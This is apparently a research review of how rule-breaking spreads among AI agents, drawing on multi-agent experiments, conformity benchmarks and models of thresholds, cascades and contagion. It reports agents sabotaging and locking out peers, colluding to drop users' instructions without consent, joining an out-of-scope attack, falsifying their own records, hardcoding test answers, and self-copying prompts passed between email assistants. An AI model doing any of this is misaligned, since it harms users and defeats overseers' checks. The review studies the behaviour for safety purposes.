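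Two agents can also push each other towards a violation without either proposing one. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* describes a feedback loop that can arise when two collaborating agents are both stuck. One may have instructions to continue until the job succeeds, while the other keeps getting permission errors. Each then urges the other to find an alternative, and the remaining alternatives may involve bypassing the permissions.

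### When agents restrain one another

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. The agents did not know about each other at first, but they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Some locked their rivals out of the system or disguised their own code as a rival's.

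Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful runs across models, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

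One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". Like some July agents, it compared its conduct with its peers', but its peers' example led it to stop. Why these agents asked for a human when none in July did is less clear. Their instructions contradicted one another, so the obvious person to ask was a human who could change them. A July agent that told a human would probably have ended the project it was working on. The models also came from different developers, and their training may explain part of the difference.

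Agents sometimes reach a truce without going back to following the rules. In some Mythos runs, they reached one only after an agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language performed best. An agent working in Rust considered which measures would look neutral while favouring its own version. The losers accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions. The agents enforced this agreement among themselves without any user's consent.

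Agents can also fail to correct one another even when one of them has the information needed. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An agent in July that doubted the common belief about the scorer would have had a similar problem, since it would have had to raise its doubt and persuade others who already agreed with each other.

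In the AISI case, a second model objected, but this had no effect. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. According to The Record, this model appeared to refuse to continue, saying it would not assist with plans involving social engineering or evading security measures. It then resumed the summary. AISI took the refusal as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. But AISI had discovered the incident through unusual network traffic, and was not monitoring the runs for such signs as they happened.

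The table compares the main cases by what passed between the agents.

| Agents | Channel | Rule at stake | What spread | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: 122 runs, seven models | Public pages on GitHub | Attack only the simulated network | Credentials, files, instructions | The campaign against real developers, as far as the accounts show |
| Moltbook: 2.8 million registered agents with many owners | Public posts, comments and votes | Owners' limits on what agents may do | Tools and instructions, some of human origin | Most posts, which received few upvotes |
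| *Agents of Chaos*: agents tested by twenty researchers | Discord and email | Obey the owner and protect private data | Unsafe practices | Some of the attacks that researchers tried |
| Anthropic: 45 copies of one model looking for flaws | Official forum | Search the assigned projects | Tools and specialised methods | No rule-breaking reported |
| Anthropic: three to eight sellers | Private channel, then only a public price list | Compete on price | Minimum prices | Price-cutting |
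| Anthropic: three copies with conflicting tasks | Shared computer and files | Leave others' work intact | Sabotage, then often a truce | Lasting conflict, in nearly all Mythos 5 runs |

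## Experiments on conformity among language models

When several copies of a model take the same forbidden action, they may be following one another, or each may have chosen it independently. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking a model the same question twice, once without showing it other agents' answers and once with them. Most of these experiments copy a design from 1950s social psychology.

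### The line-judgement experiment

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch described showing groups of seven to nine male college students one line on a card and three lines on another. Each student said aloud which of the three matched the single line. All but one were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end of the row and heard most of their answers before he spoke.

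People who compare such lines on their own make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 subjects gave the group's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time on those 12 rounds. About a quarter of them never went along with the group, and some did nearly every time.

The error rate rose with the size of the group up to three opponents, then changed little. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. With larger groups of up to 15, the rate stayed between 31 and 37 per cent.

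When a single ally gave the correct answer, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. Errors fell to 9 per cent even when a dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's. If an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, subjects yielded about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if the ally left the room instead.

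Asch also interviewed the subjects. Some had decided they must be wrong, and others had gone along to avoid spoiling the results. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had, and subjects with an ally denied that the ally had made them independent. The subjects were therefore poor judges of how much the group had influenced them, which is a reason to be careful about trusting the motives that AI agents write down.

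### How researchers test models

In a typical experiment, the researcher asks a model a question and records its answer, then repeats the question in a second prompt that lists answers supposedly given by other participants. These peers are usually only text in the prompt, so every model sees the same group, but the peers can't respond to what the model writes.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) used this method in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* to build BenchForm, a test of 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which need several steps of reasoning. They gave it to 11 models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Six scripted peers answer before the model does, all correctly in one version and all incorrectly in another. In a longer version, the peers answer correctly for several rounds and then all give the same wrong answer, to test whether a good record makes them more persuasive.

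Other researchers tailored the peers' answers to the model being tested. For the KAIROS benchmark, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, first recorded what each model answered and how confident it was. They then had each peer repeat that answer, give the alternative that the model found most plausible, or give a different alternative. They tested five fairly small Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 questions. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, worked mainly with GPT-4o mini and measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each answer. Some of their questions asked for opinions and had no correct answer.

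The models in these 2025 studies are now old, but researchers have since repeated the basic experiment on newer ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, graded more than a million responses from 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 such models on nine tasks, including a written version of the line judgement.

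The most recent test, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), covers six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked each model to fill in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. They measured how often it chose each word when answering alone and how that changed when other participants all chose a different one.

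### Measuring conformity against a baseline

A model that gives the same wrong answer as its peers may have been going to give it anyway. Researchers therefore look at the questions that the model got right alone, and count how many of those answers it changes:

conformity rate = (right alone, but peers' wrong answer with peers) ÷ (right alone)

A conformity rate should measure how often a model switches from a correct answer to its peers' wrong one. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions alone and gets 800 right. The researcher then adds peers who all give the same wrong answer to each question, and the model agrees with them on 260 questions. On 60 of these, it had already chosen that wrong answer alone, and on another 40 it switched from a different wrong answer. It switched from a correct answer on the remaining 160, so its conformity rate is 160 ÷ 800, or 20 per cent. Counting all 260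 questions would give a misleading rate of 26 per cent.

Even 20 points may be slightly too high, because a model can change its answer when someone asks it the same question twice. If it switched to the same wrong answers on 24 of the 800 questions in a second run without peers, that would account for 3 of the 20 points, and the peers would account for about 17. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou make this correction by taking the share of trials in which the model chose the peers' word with peers present and subtracting the share in which it chose that word without peers.

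Studies define the conformity rate differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Weng and colleagues count any correct answer that becomes wrong, whether or not the new answer matches the peers'. Cho and colleagues count every change of answer, and found that 3 per cent of answers changed even when the peer agreed with the model. Most changes do go towards the group. When Hussain and Nielbo's models abandoned a correct answer, they adopted the peers' answer in 84 to 89 per cent of cases, even on questions with no list of options, where the model had to write out the answer itself.

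In one version of the BenchForm test, the peers are wrong for several rounds and then give the correct answer. Five models, each the largest tested from its series, gave wrong answers to an average of 47.2 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. Weng and colleagues report this as a conformity rate, but a model that contradicts peers who are right has moved away from the group, which isn't conformity in the ordinary sense. The result shows how readily models learn to distrust their peers.

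### How often models follow a wrong group

The same five models gave up 23.5 per cent of their correct answers when six peers were wrong. The rate was 31.3 per cent when the peers had been right in earlier rounds.

Hussain and Nielbo found that the rate of conformity depends heavily on the kind of question. Their table covers a broad general-knowledge test (MMLU), hard science questions (GPQA) and short factual questions without answer options (SimpleQA). The unanimous groups had four members.

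| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most were wrong and one was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All gave it and claimed to be certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All gave it with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. To reduce this problem, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four peers still overturned 14.7 per cent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA.

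Soffer and colleagues found a lower average conformity rate of 13.3 per cent with seven wrong peers. But the rate for a single set of models runs from 23 to 71 per cent depending on the questions, and individual models range from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent on MMLU alone, so the lower average does not show that models conform less than the students of the 1950s did.

The newest models still follow their peers, but only towards answers they might have given themselves. When ten participants chose a word that the model sometimes chose when answering alone, that word's share of the model's answers rose by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rise was 30 points for a word that the model had never chosen alone but that was close in meaning to its favourite. For a word with a very different meaning, the share changed by no more than 2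 points in any model.

Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so this experiment shows that peers' choices influence the newest models when more than one answer seems acceptable. It doesn't show that these models give up correct answers. The finding may still matter for rule-following, since many rules leave room for interpretation.

### What raises and lowers conformity

Most studies find that more peers have more influence, though the effect levels off. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, influence grew between one and five participants and changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. This resembles what Asch found with people, although Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe it as counterintuitive. If it also holds on a message board, a newcomer who sees five agents breaking a rule may be influenced almost as much as one who sees five hundred. None of these studies tested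 groups near that size.

#### The effect of a dissenter

An ally helps models resist the majority less reliably than it helped the students. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one correct dissenter lowered conformity by about a third on MMLU and by less than a quarter on SimpleQA, compared with three-quarters in the original experiment. They attribute the effect to what the dissenter says rather than to the break in unanimity.

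Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit when the ally and the wrong majority belonged to the same group. They told each model that it belonged to a group, such as "Group Blue" or AI assistants, and labelled its peers as members of that group or another. When the whole majority came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.7 per cent without an ally and 16.4 per cent with an ally from that group. An ally from the other group raised it to 21.4 per cent. The outsider's correct answer seems to have made the model more likely to side with its own group.

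A dissenter can also have opposite effects on different models. Weng and colleagues found that Llama3-70B erred much more often when its peers were unanimous than when one disagreed. With Qwen2-72B, a single dissenter raised the error rate from about 30 to about 40 per cent in the version of the experiment where peers had earned the model's trust. Designers therefore can't assume that adding one honest agent to a team will protect the others.

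#### What the model knows and can check

Models are easier to sway when they are unsure. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini changed its answer most often when it was unsure of its own answer and already thought a peer's answer fairly likely. It changed 48 per cent of its answers when the peer gave the model's own second choice, and 29 per cent when the peer gave the answer the model considered least likely.

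Knowledge of the subject helps models resist conformity for the same reason. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of –0.92 between how accurate the models were and how often they conformed. Conformity was highest where a model had no way to work out the answer. On SimpleQA, for example, peers overturned 77.5 per cent of answers that were numbers, compared with 59.8 per cent of those that named a person.

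The number of parameters made no difference to conformity across these 23 models. Weng and colleagues found that larger models were more independent, but their clearest example compares two models from the same family, a small and a large Qwen2. Larger models in a family also tend to know more, so the two findings are compatible.

The July agents had no easy way to test their belief about the scorer. These results suggest that a model would accept that kind of claim from its peers, although the agents also had other reasons to believe it.

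#### Who the peers are

Models conform more to peers described as experts. GPT-4o mini changed its answer 55 per cent of the time when the prompt described the peer as an expert in the subject of the question, and 48 per cent when the peer was an expert in another field. Describing peers as safe has a larger effect. Soffer and colleagues found that conformity rose from 13.3 to 19.6 per cent when they labelled the wrong peers as "safety-aligned", and fell to 6.2 per cent when they labelled them as not safety-aligned. These labels were only words in the prompt, and any agent on an open message board could make the same claim about itself.

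Models are also more easily swayed by peers that have agreed with them before. In KAIROS, a peer's record consists of how often it has agreed with the model, not how often it has been right. One Qwen model with 14 billion parameters kept 67.5 per cent of its correct answers when peers that had never agreed with it proposed a plausible alternative, but only 54 per cent when the peers had always agreed with it.

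Soffer and colleagues, who refer to the July agents' talk of "the swarm", found some support for the idea that copies of one model especially trust one another. Conformity rose to 17.4 per cent when the model was told that it and its peers were all AI assistants and that other participants were human. A wrong majority labelled as human had about the same influence as an unlabelled one. Peers from the model's own family had a similar effect to other in-groups, but the result was not statistically significant. The increases were small and mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so shared identity seems to be a minor influence, at least on questions of this kind.

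#### How peers present their answer

Models find peers slightly more persuasive when the peers give a short reason, and less persuasive when they claim to be certain. The effect of claimed certainty appeared on all three of Hussain and Nielbo's question sets and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini changed its answer more often when it read the peers who disagreed with it before those who agreed, although the information was the same. If a message board shows the newest posts first, that order could therefore affect how an agent judges a dispute.

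#### Instructions, reasoning and training

The simple instructions "Please be agreeable" and "Please be stubborn" each left the rate at which GPT-4o mini changed its answers to factual questions at 55 per cent. More elaborate prompts do reduce conformity in some models. When Weng and colleagues asked Llama3-70B to check its answer, trusted peers misled it on 22.8 per cent of questions, down from 44.4 per cent. The same request raised the rate for Qwen2-72B from 30.5 to 45 per cent, because the model tended to side with the majority when it reconsidered.

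A prompt that makes a model more likely to keep its answers can also stop it from learning from peers who are right. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured how often a model kept a correct answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it corrected a mistake when its peers were right. The best method from earlier work improved the first rate by 7.9 points on MMLU but worsened the second by 15.3 points. All the prompts that asked for an immediate answer improved one rate and worsened the other.

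Song and colleagues express the overall effect on accuracy in a formula. If *p* is the share of questions that a model gets right alone, *R* the share of those it keeps right with peers, and *U* the share of its mistakes that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 – *p*)*U* – *p*(1 – *R*)

For example, a model that is right on 70 per cent of questions, keeps 70 per cent of those answers and corrects 40 per cent of its mistakes gains 12 percentage points and loses 21, so its accuracy falls by 9 points. Song and colleagues found that the models generally lost more correct answers than they gained. This was partly because of how they built the test. Whenever a model was right, every peer that disagreed was wrong, but when a model was wrong, only one of the three kinds of peer gave the correct answer.

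Reasoning step by step seems to reduce conformity more than instructions to be independent. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, it halved conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Hussain and Nielbo found that it made models both steadier and more open to correction, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. In other subjects, it involved the same trade-off between the two as the other methods.

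The effect of training on conformity depends on what the training rewards. When Song and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers given among peers, the share of their own correct answers that the models kept fell by 16 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers changed this share by at most one point.

### From wrong answers to broken rules

These experiments all scored the models' answers. No rule governed which answer they gave, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. An agent that follows its peers into a forbidden action breaks a rule, which goes beyond accepting a mistaken fact.

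Many of the July agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They would have done well on a test that scored only their answers, so a test of conformity in conduct has to record what the agent does. Llama3-70B showed a milder form of this inconsistency in BenchForm, where it sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the group's answer.

Researchers can measure conduct against a baseline in the same way. They would give an agent a task and a rule, then count how often it breaks the rule when alone and when among peers who break it. If it broke the rule in 5 of 100 runs alone and 30 of 100 with peers, the effect would be 25 percentage points. Some of that increase could come from the peers showing the agent a method it wouldn't have found alone. To measure how much, researchers could run the agent without peers but have it read about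 the same method in a document.

Arguments from peers seem to affect an agent's conduct differently from its factual answers. In the Check Point experiment described earlier, which Laurmaa reports, the agent broke a rule less often when teammates argued for breaking it. On factual questions, peers were slightly more persuasive when they gave reasons. A speculative explanation is that an argument can be evidence about a fact, but an argument for breaking a rule may alert the agent that someone wants it to misbehave.

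The agent in that experiment broke the rule more often after seeing its teammates abandon it. This setup is closer to the classic design, in which the group gives its answer without arguing for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* also has something like a no-peer baseline, in which agents worked alone and seldom cheated. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* found that one honest agent could reduce cheating, which is the nearest equivalent to the dissenter effect. That result is worth testing on many more models, since allies have mixed effects on factual questions.

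Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that conformity on small matters could lead to conformity on larger ones. A model that rejects a distant answer might still reach it through a series of small, plausible steps, each supported by a few peers. Posts on OpenAI's first message board progressed somewhat like this, from requests for missing files to ways around the company's restrictions. But Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested each word separately, so their experiment doesn't show that accepting one step makes a model more likely to accept the next.

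### Long runs with tools

A model in a conformity experiment usually answers in seconds and cannot investigate. Many of the July agents ran for days, wrote millions of tokens and could test what others told them. This should have made them harder to mislead about anything they could check, and they did quickly reject a false prediction about when their environments would reset.

The July agents reasoned at length, but most of them still joined the attack. The finding that step-by-step reasoning halves conformity is therefore little reassurance about how agents will act. Reasoning helps most when a model can use it to derive the right answer, and these agents already knew that the attack was out of scope. They could also use their reasoning to work out what they might gain by joining.

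Peers may have more influence on a model after longer contact. Weng and colleagues found that peers misled Llama3-70B on 33.9 per cent of questions after being right in one earlier round, and on 44.4 per cent after being right in five. Agents on a message board may see many useful posts from a peer before it proposes something forbidden. However, five rounds of a quiz are very different from several days of shared work, and an agent on a real board also sees its peers make mistakes.

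Scripted peers also leave out most of the pressure that METR documented in the self-risking experiments. They can't assign a job, set a deadline or remind an agent of a promise. Testing that kind of pressure would require peers that respond to what the agent writes, and a task where the agent would lose something by quitting.

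## How a violation spreads, and how much of it peers cause

Experiments with scripted peers test how one agent responds to a group whose behavior stays the same. On a real message board, each agent that breaks a rule changes what the next one sees, so a small difference in how readily agents follow one another can determine whether a few agents break the rule or hundreds do. Social scientists have built several models of this process in people. Some fit the July case better than others, but none can show that peers caused the spread.

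### Thresholds

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each member of a crowd joins in once a certain number of others have done so. That number is the person's threshold, the point at which joining starts to look worthwhile. If *F*(*x*) is the share of the group with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r*(*t*) is the share that has joined by step *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

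Suppose 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 breaks the rule on its own, the agent with threshold 1 then joins it, and so on until all 100 have broken the rule. If the agent with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first agent would still break the rule, but nobody would join it. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet someone who saw only the outcomes would think the two groups were completely different.

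People in a crowd differ in temperament, whereas copies of one model differ only in their tasks, their budgets, what they have read, and chance, so their thresholds for joining in may be close together. Suppose each of 100 copies will break a rule once 10 others have. Nine spontaneous violations would not spread, but a tenth would lead all the remaining copies to break the rule. A developer could test such a group several times and see almost no violations, then see every copy break the rule in the next test.

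*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* gives some idea of coding agents' thresholds. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by taking a shortcut that its instructions forbade. It could also read a record of its teammates' work. The table shows how many agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
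|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

If each agent had a fixed threshold, these figures mean that 77 per cent of the GPT-4.1 agents needed to see one cheat before cheating themselves. Another 6 per cent, and about a third of the Terra agents, would not cheat even after seeing three. But each agent saw only one version of the record, so every copy of a model may instead have had the same chance of cheating after seeing a given number of cheats.

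The model can reproduce what happened in July, when participation in the attack stayed near 20 per cent and then passed 90 per cent. Suppose 20 of 100 agents would attack regardless of what the others did, and the other 80 have thresholds spread evenly from 30 to 69. Participation stays at 20. Then somebody posts a method that works, which makes joining more attractive and lowers those 80 thresholds by ten. Participation then rises from 20 to 22, 26, 34, 50, 82 and 100.

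The same news could also have lowered every agent's threshold to zero, so that each joined as soon as it read about the method, regardless of how many others had. Because agents read the board at different times, this too would produce a steep rise over several hours.

### Information cascades

In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how a group can settle on a false belief even when every member reasons well. Members decide one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier members chose, but not the evidence behind their choices. An information cascade begins when those choices outweigh any private evidence the next member could have, so that member copies them regardless of its own evidence.

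Suppose agents want to know whether a shortcut works, with both answers equally likely at the start. Each runs its own test, which is right 70 per cent of the time. The first agent goes by its test. The second also goes by its own test, because if the two disagree the evidence is balanced, and the model assumes that an agent breaks a tie in favour of its own result. If the first two agents make the same choice, the third can infer that both tests agreed. Even if its own test disagrees, the odds in favour of their answer are

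(0.7 ÷ 0.3)² × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 7 ÷ 3

which is a probability of 70 per cent. The third agent therefore follows them. Since it would have done so whatever its test showed, its choice adds no information, and the fourth agent is in the same position.

The first two tests are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 42 per cent they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is

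0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5 per cent

An agent relying only on its own test would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so it makes sense for each agent to follow the others. But the group then leaves most of its test results unused. If 11 agents pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, and 100 agents would almost never be wrong. A cascade starts within the first ten agents almost 99 per cent of the time, and a thousand agents may then agree on the basis of only two tests.

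The July board's false belief about the scorer does not fit the cascade model well, even though many agents shared it. Agents in a cascade ignore their own evidence, and METR describes no agent that disregarded evidence against the belief because others disagreed. The model also assumes that agents have independent evidence, but some of these agents had read the same misleading ExploitGym paper themselves, so pooling their evidence would not have helped.

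The board passed the belief on to agents that may not have checked the source. The founder's handover, for example, included the belief and also led the founder's successor to skip inspecting some code. Skipping a check, like ignoring its result, leaves a group with less evidence than its size suggests. METR does not report how many of the agents that held the belief had opened the paper, so it is unclear how much the belief spread this way.

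Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence, so one strong piece of public evidence can end them. Agents on the board dropped a theory about when environments would reset as soon as a prediction failed publicly. The belief about the scorer was never publicly tested that way.

A cascade concerns facts, and most July agents were not mistaken about the rule. Agents can still treat a peer's conduct as evidence of what a group allows. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, a scripted teammate told three agents in a chat that it had cheated and that everyone did. Among the agents that then cheated, 13.7 per cent called cheating normal practice, compared with 3.4 per cent when the teammate said nothing. The agents rarely repeated the teammate's words. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning that agents should write the expected answer into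 the code. It seems to have inferred a norm for the whole team largely from one message.

### Contagion

Models of contagion, which come from the study of disease, ignore reasons and count cases:

new adopters per adopter = readers reached × chance that a reader adopts

If the result is below one, the behaviour dies out. At one half, for example, each violation leads to an average of one more in total. If the result is two, the number of new violators doubles at every step until few agents remain to convert.

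The longer a message stays on a board, the more readers it can reach, even after the agent that posted it has stopped running. About 1,200 agents found the July board in roughly five days, an average of about ten an hour. A message that disappeared after an hour would have reached about ten newcomers, while one that stayed up for the whole period could have reached all 1,200. If 2 per cent of readers adopted what the message described, the first would produce 0.2 new adopters and the second 24.

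The real difference was probably smaller, because a list of tens of thousands of messages is hard to read and readers are less likely to notice an old post among all the later ones. METR weighted the board's traffic by how much readers changed their behavior and found that influence was highly concentrated, so few posts would have close to the average number of adopters.

Whether an agent adopts a violation from the board depends partly on how much work that takes. At least three agents seem to have found a way to falsify new entries in their own records before the technique spread. One of them stopped running about 22 seconds later, and the other two do not appear to have posted anything that was easy to reuse. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent called GSTX[big] posted a ready-made version. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified entries, and METR eventually found 96 transcripts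 with clear evidence of this. METR warns that its reconstructed times may be wrong, so the order of the first discoveries is uncertain. If that order is right, inventing the technique was fairly common, and its spread depended on an agent posting a version that others could easily reuse.

#### Contagion in a network

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* tracked how cheating spread through networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The experimenter planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. In networks where the honest agents said nothing, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. It reached only 12 per cent where the honest agents posted warnings.

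Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for agents without one. At that rate, a cheater with six neighbours would produce about 2.6 new cheaters. Cheating actually grew only about 1.4-fold per round, because cheaters often shared neighbours, some of those neighbours were already cheating, and a quarter of the positions belonged to planted agents that could not change.

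Contagion cannot explain how most of the first cheaters started. About 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in a network (11 per cent) cheated in that round, but at most six of them could see the planted cheat. A separate experiment suggests why the others cheated. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The agents that cheated had learned from their peers that honest work would fail, without any peer showing them how to cheat.

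Exposure to a planted cheater produced a growing outbreak of cheating on one programming problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated, despite the same kind of exposure.

#### What carries over to the next task

In another experiment, agents solved one problem and then a new one for which the record was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32 per cent if it had seen an empty record. The tendency to cheat therefore lasted within an agent's run but mostly did not pass to the next agent through notes. This suggests that a board that keeps the original example in view may spread cheating more than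 notes passed between agents.

#### Text that copies itself

The agents in these experiments chose to imitate. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents had passed on an idea rather than a piece of text. Self-copying prompts, by contrast, are malicious instructions placed in something a model will read. They lead the model to repeat them in its own output, where the next model reads them.

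In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built one such prompt, which spread between AI email assistants, and Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed a similar effect among agents that exchange messages. Those experiments used models that are now old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

An agent that imitates a peer's violation has usually considered what it would gain, and it may never tell anyone what it did. A model can pass on a self-copying prompt without seeking any benefit or taking any other forbidden action. How likely it is to adopt the prompt depends on whether it mistakes the text for an instruction it should obey, rather than on whether its task is hopeless or its peers seem to approve.

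METR does not describe anything on the July board that copied itself in this way. The closest case was an assignment to recruit other agents, which meant passing a request on to them. Agents could refuse such requests.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Conventions also spread on the board, separately from violations and beliefs. Agents needed a common way to address one another, and it hardly mattered which they chose as long as they agreed. Researchers study this kind of agreement with the naming game, in which two players each choose a name for something and succeed if the names match. Players remember their past rounds and use them to guess what the next partner will say.

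Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play this game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). The populations settled on a shared name without any agent coordinating them. They could also develop a collective preference for certain names even when agents tested individually had none. If the same happens with norms, a developer who tests single copies of a model could miss a preference that appears only after many rounds of interaction.

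Ashery and colleagues also found that small groups of agents in the game could replace an established name with a new one by never giving way. They cite controlled experiments with people in which the tipping point was about 25 per cent of the group. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes to between 30 and 40 per cent for conventions about gender in corporate leadership. On a board of 1,200 agents, 25 per cent would be 300 agents and 0.3 per cent about four.

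The tipping points for conventions don't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent could expect to learn something from stolen data however few others were looking, whereas a name is useful only if others use it too. The human figure is therefore not comparable with the 20 per cent of July agents that were already attacking when participation took off.

They fit the board's working rules better, such as waiting for a GO. Even there, the numbers concern replacing an existing convention, and starting one took much less. The founder began its messages with "zz", and nearly everyone who found the board adopted the prefix.

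### Why similar behaviour proves little

In 1993, the economist Charles Manski described three reasons why members of a group may behave alike. They may be responding to one another's behaviour, or to the kind of people in the group. They may also share traits or circumstances that lead them to act alike without influencing one another. Manski called the difficulty of telling these explanations apart by observation the reflection problem. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about mirrors can't tell whether a person's movements cause the reflection's or the other way round.

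An agent on the July board might have attacked because others were attacking (a peer effect), because it faced the same kind of unsolvable task and had access to the same method as the others (shared context), or because it was a copy of a model that tends to attack (a shared trait).

A simple equation shows why the totals cannot settle the matter. Let *a* be the chance that an agent joins for reasons of its own, and let *b* measure how strongly it responds to the share *y* of the group that has joined. If *b* is less than one, participation settles where *y* = *a* + *by*, so

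*y* = *a* ÷ (1 – *b*)

Participation of 90 per cent could mean that *a* is 0.9 and peers have no effect, or equally that *a* is only 0.18 and *b* is 0.8, in which case peers multiply participation by five. The earlier level of 20 per cent also fits both accounts, with *a* at 0.2 in the first and 0.04 in the second. In both, something raised *a* by a factor of four and a half on 11 July. The accounts differ in how many agents would have joined if none could see the others.

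Shared information makes it harder to tell how much of the rule-breaking peers caused. Agents got a working method from a peer, so in one sense everything that followed from it was a peer effect, but they might have used the same method just as readily if they had found it in a manual.

### What random assignment shows

Researchers can avoid Manski's problem by deciding at random what each agent sees. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* did this with 420 teams of three agents. Each agent had a coding task with one faulty test, and its instructions said that three earlier attempts had failed. Once all three had run their tests, a scripted fourth member either admitted cheating, reported that it had left the test failing and explained why, or stayed silent. The second column of the table shows how many agents had written the faulty test's expected answer into their code by their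 first test run, before the fourth member spoke.

| Model | Had already cheated | Silent peer | Honest peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.8% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
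| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model affected the cheating rate far more than the choice of peer. Across all seven models, a cheating peer raised the rate from 62.9 to 66.2 per cent, and an honest peer lowered it to 55.7 per cent. DeepSeek accounts for much of both changes. Being in a team made little difference in itself. DeepSeek agents with a silent peer cheated about as often as the 77.5 per cent recorded in an earlier study when they worked alone.

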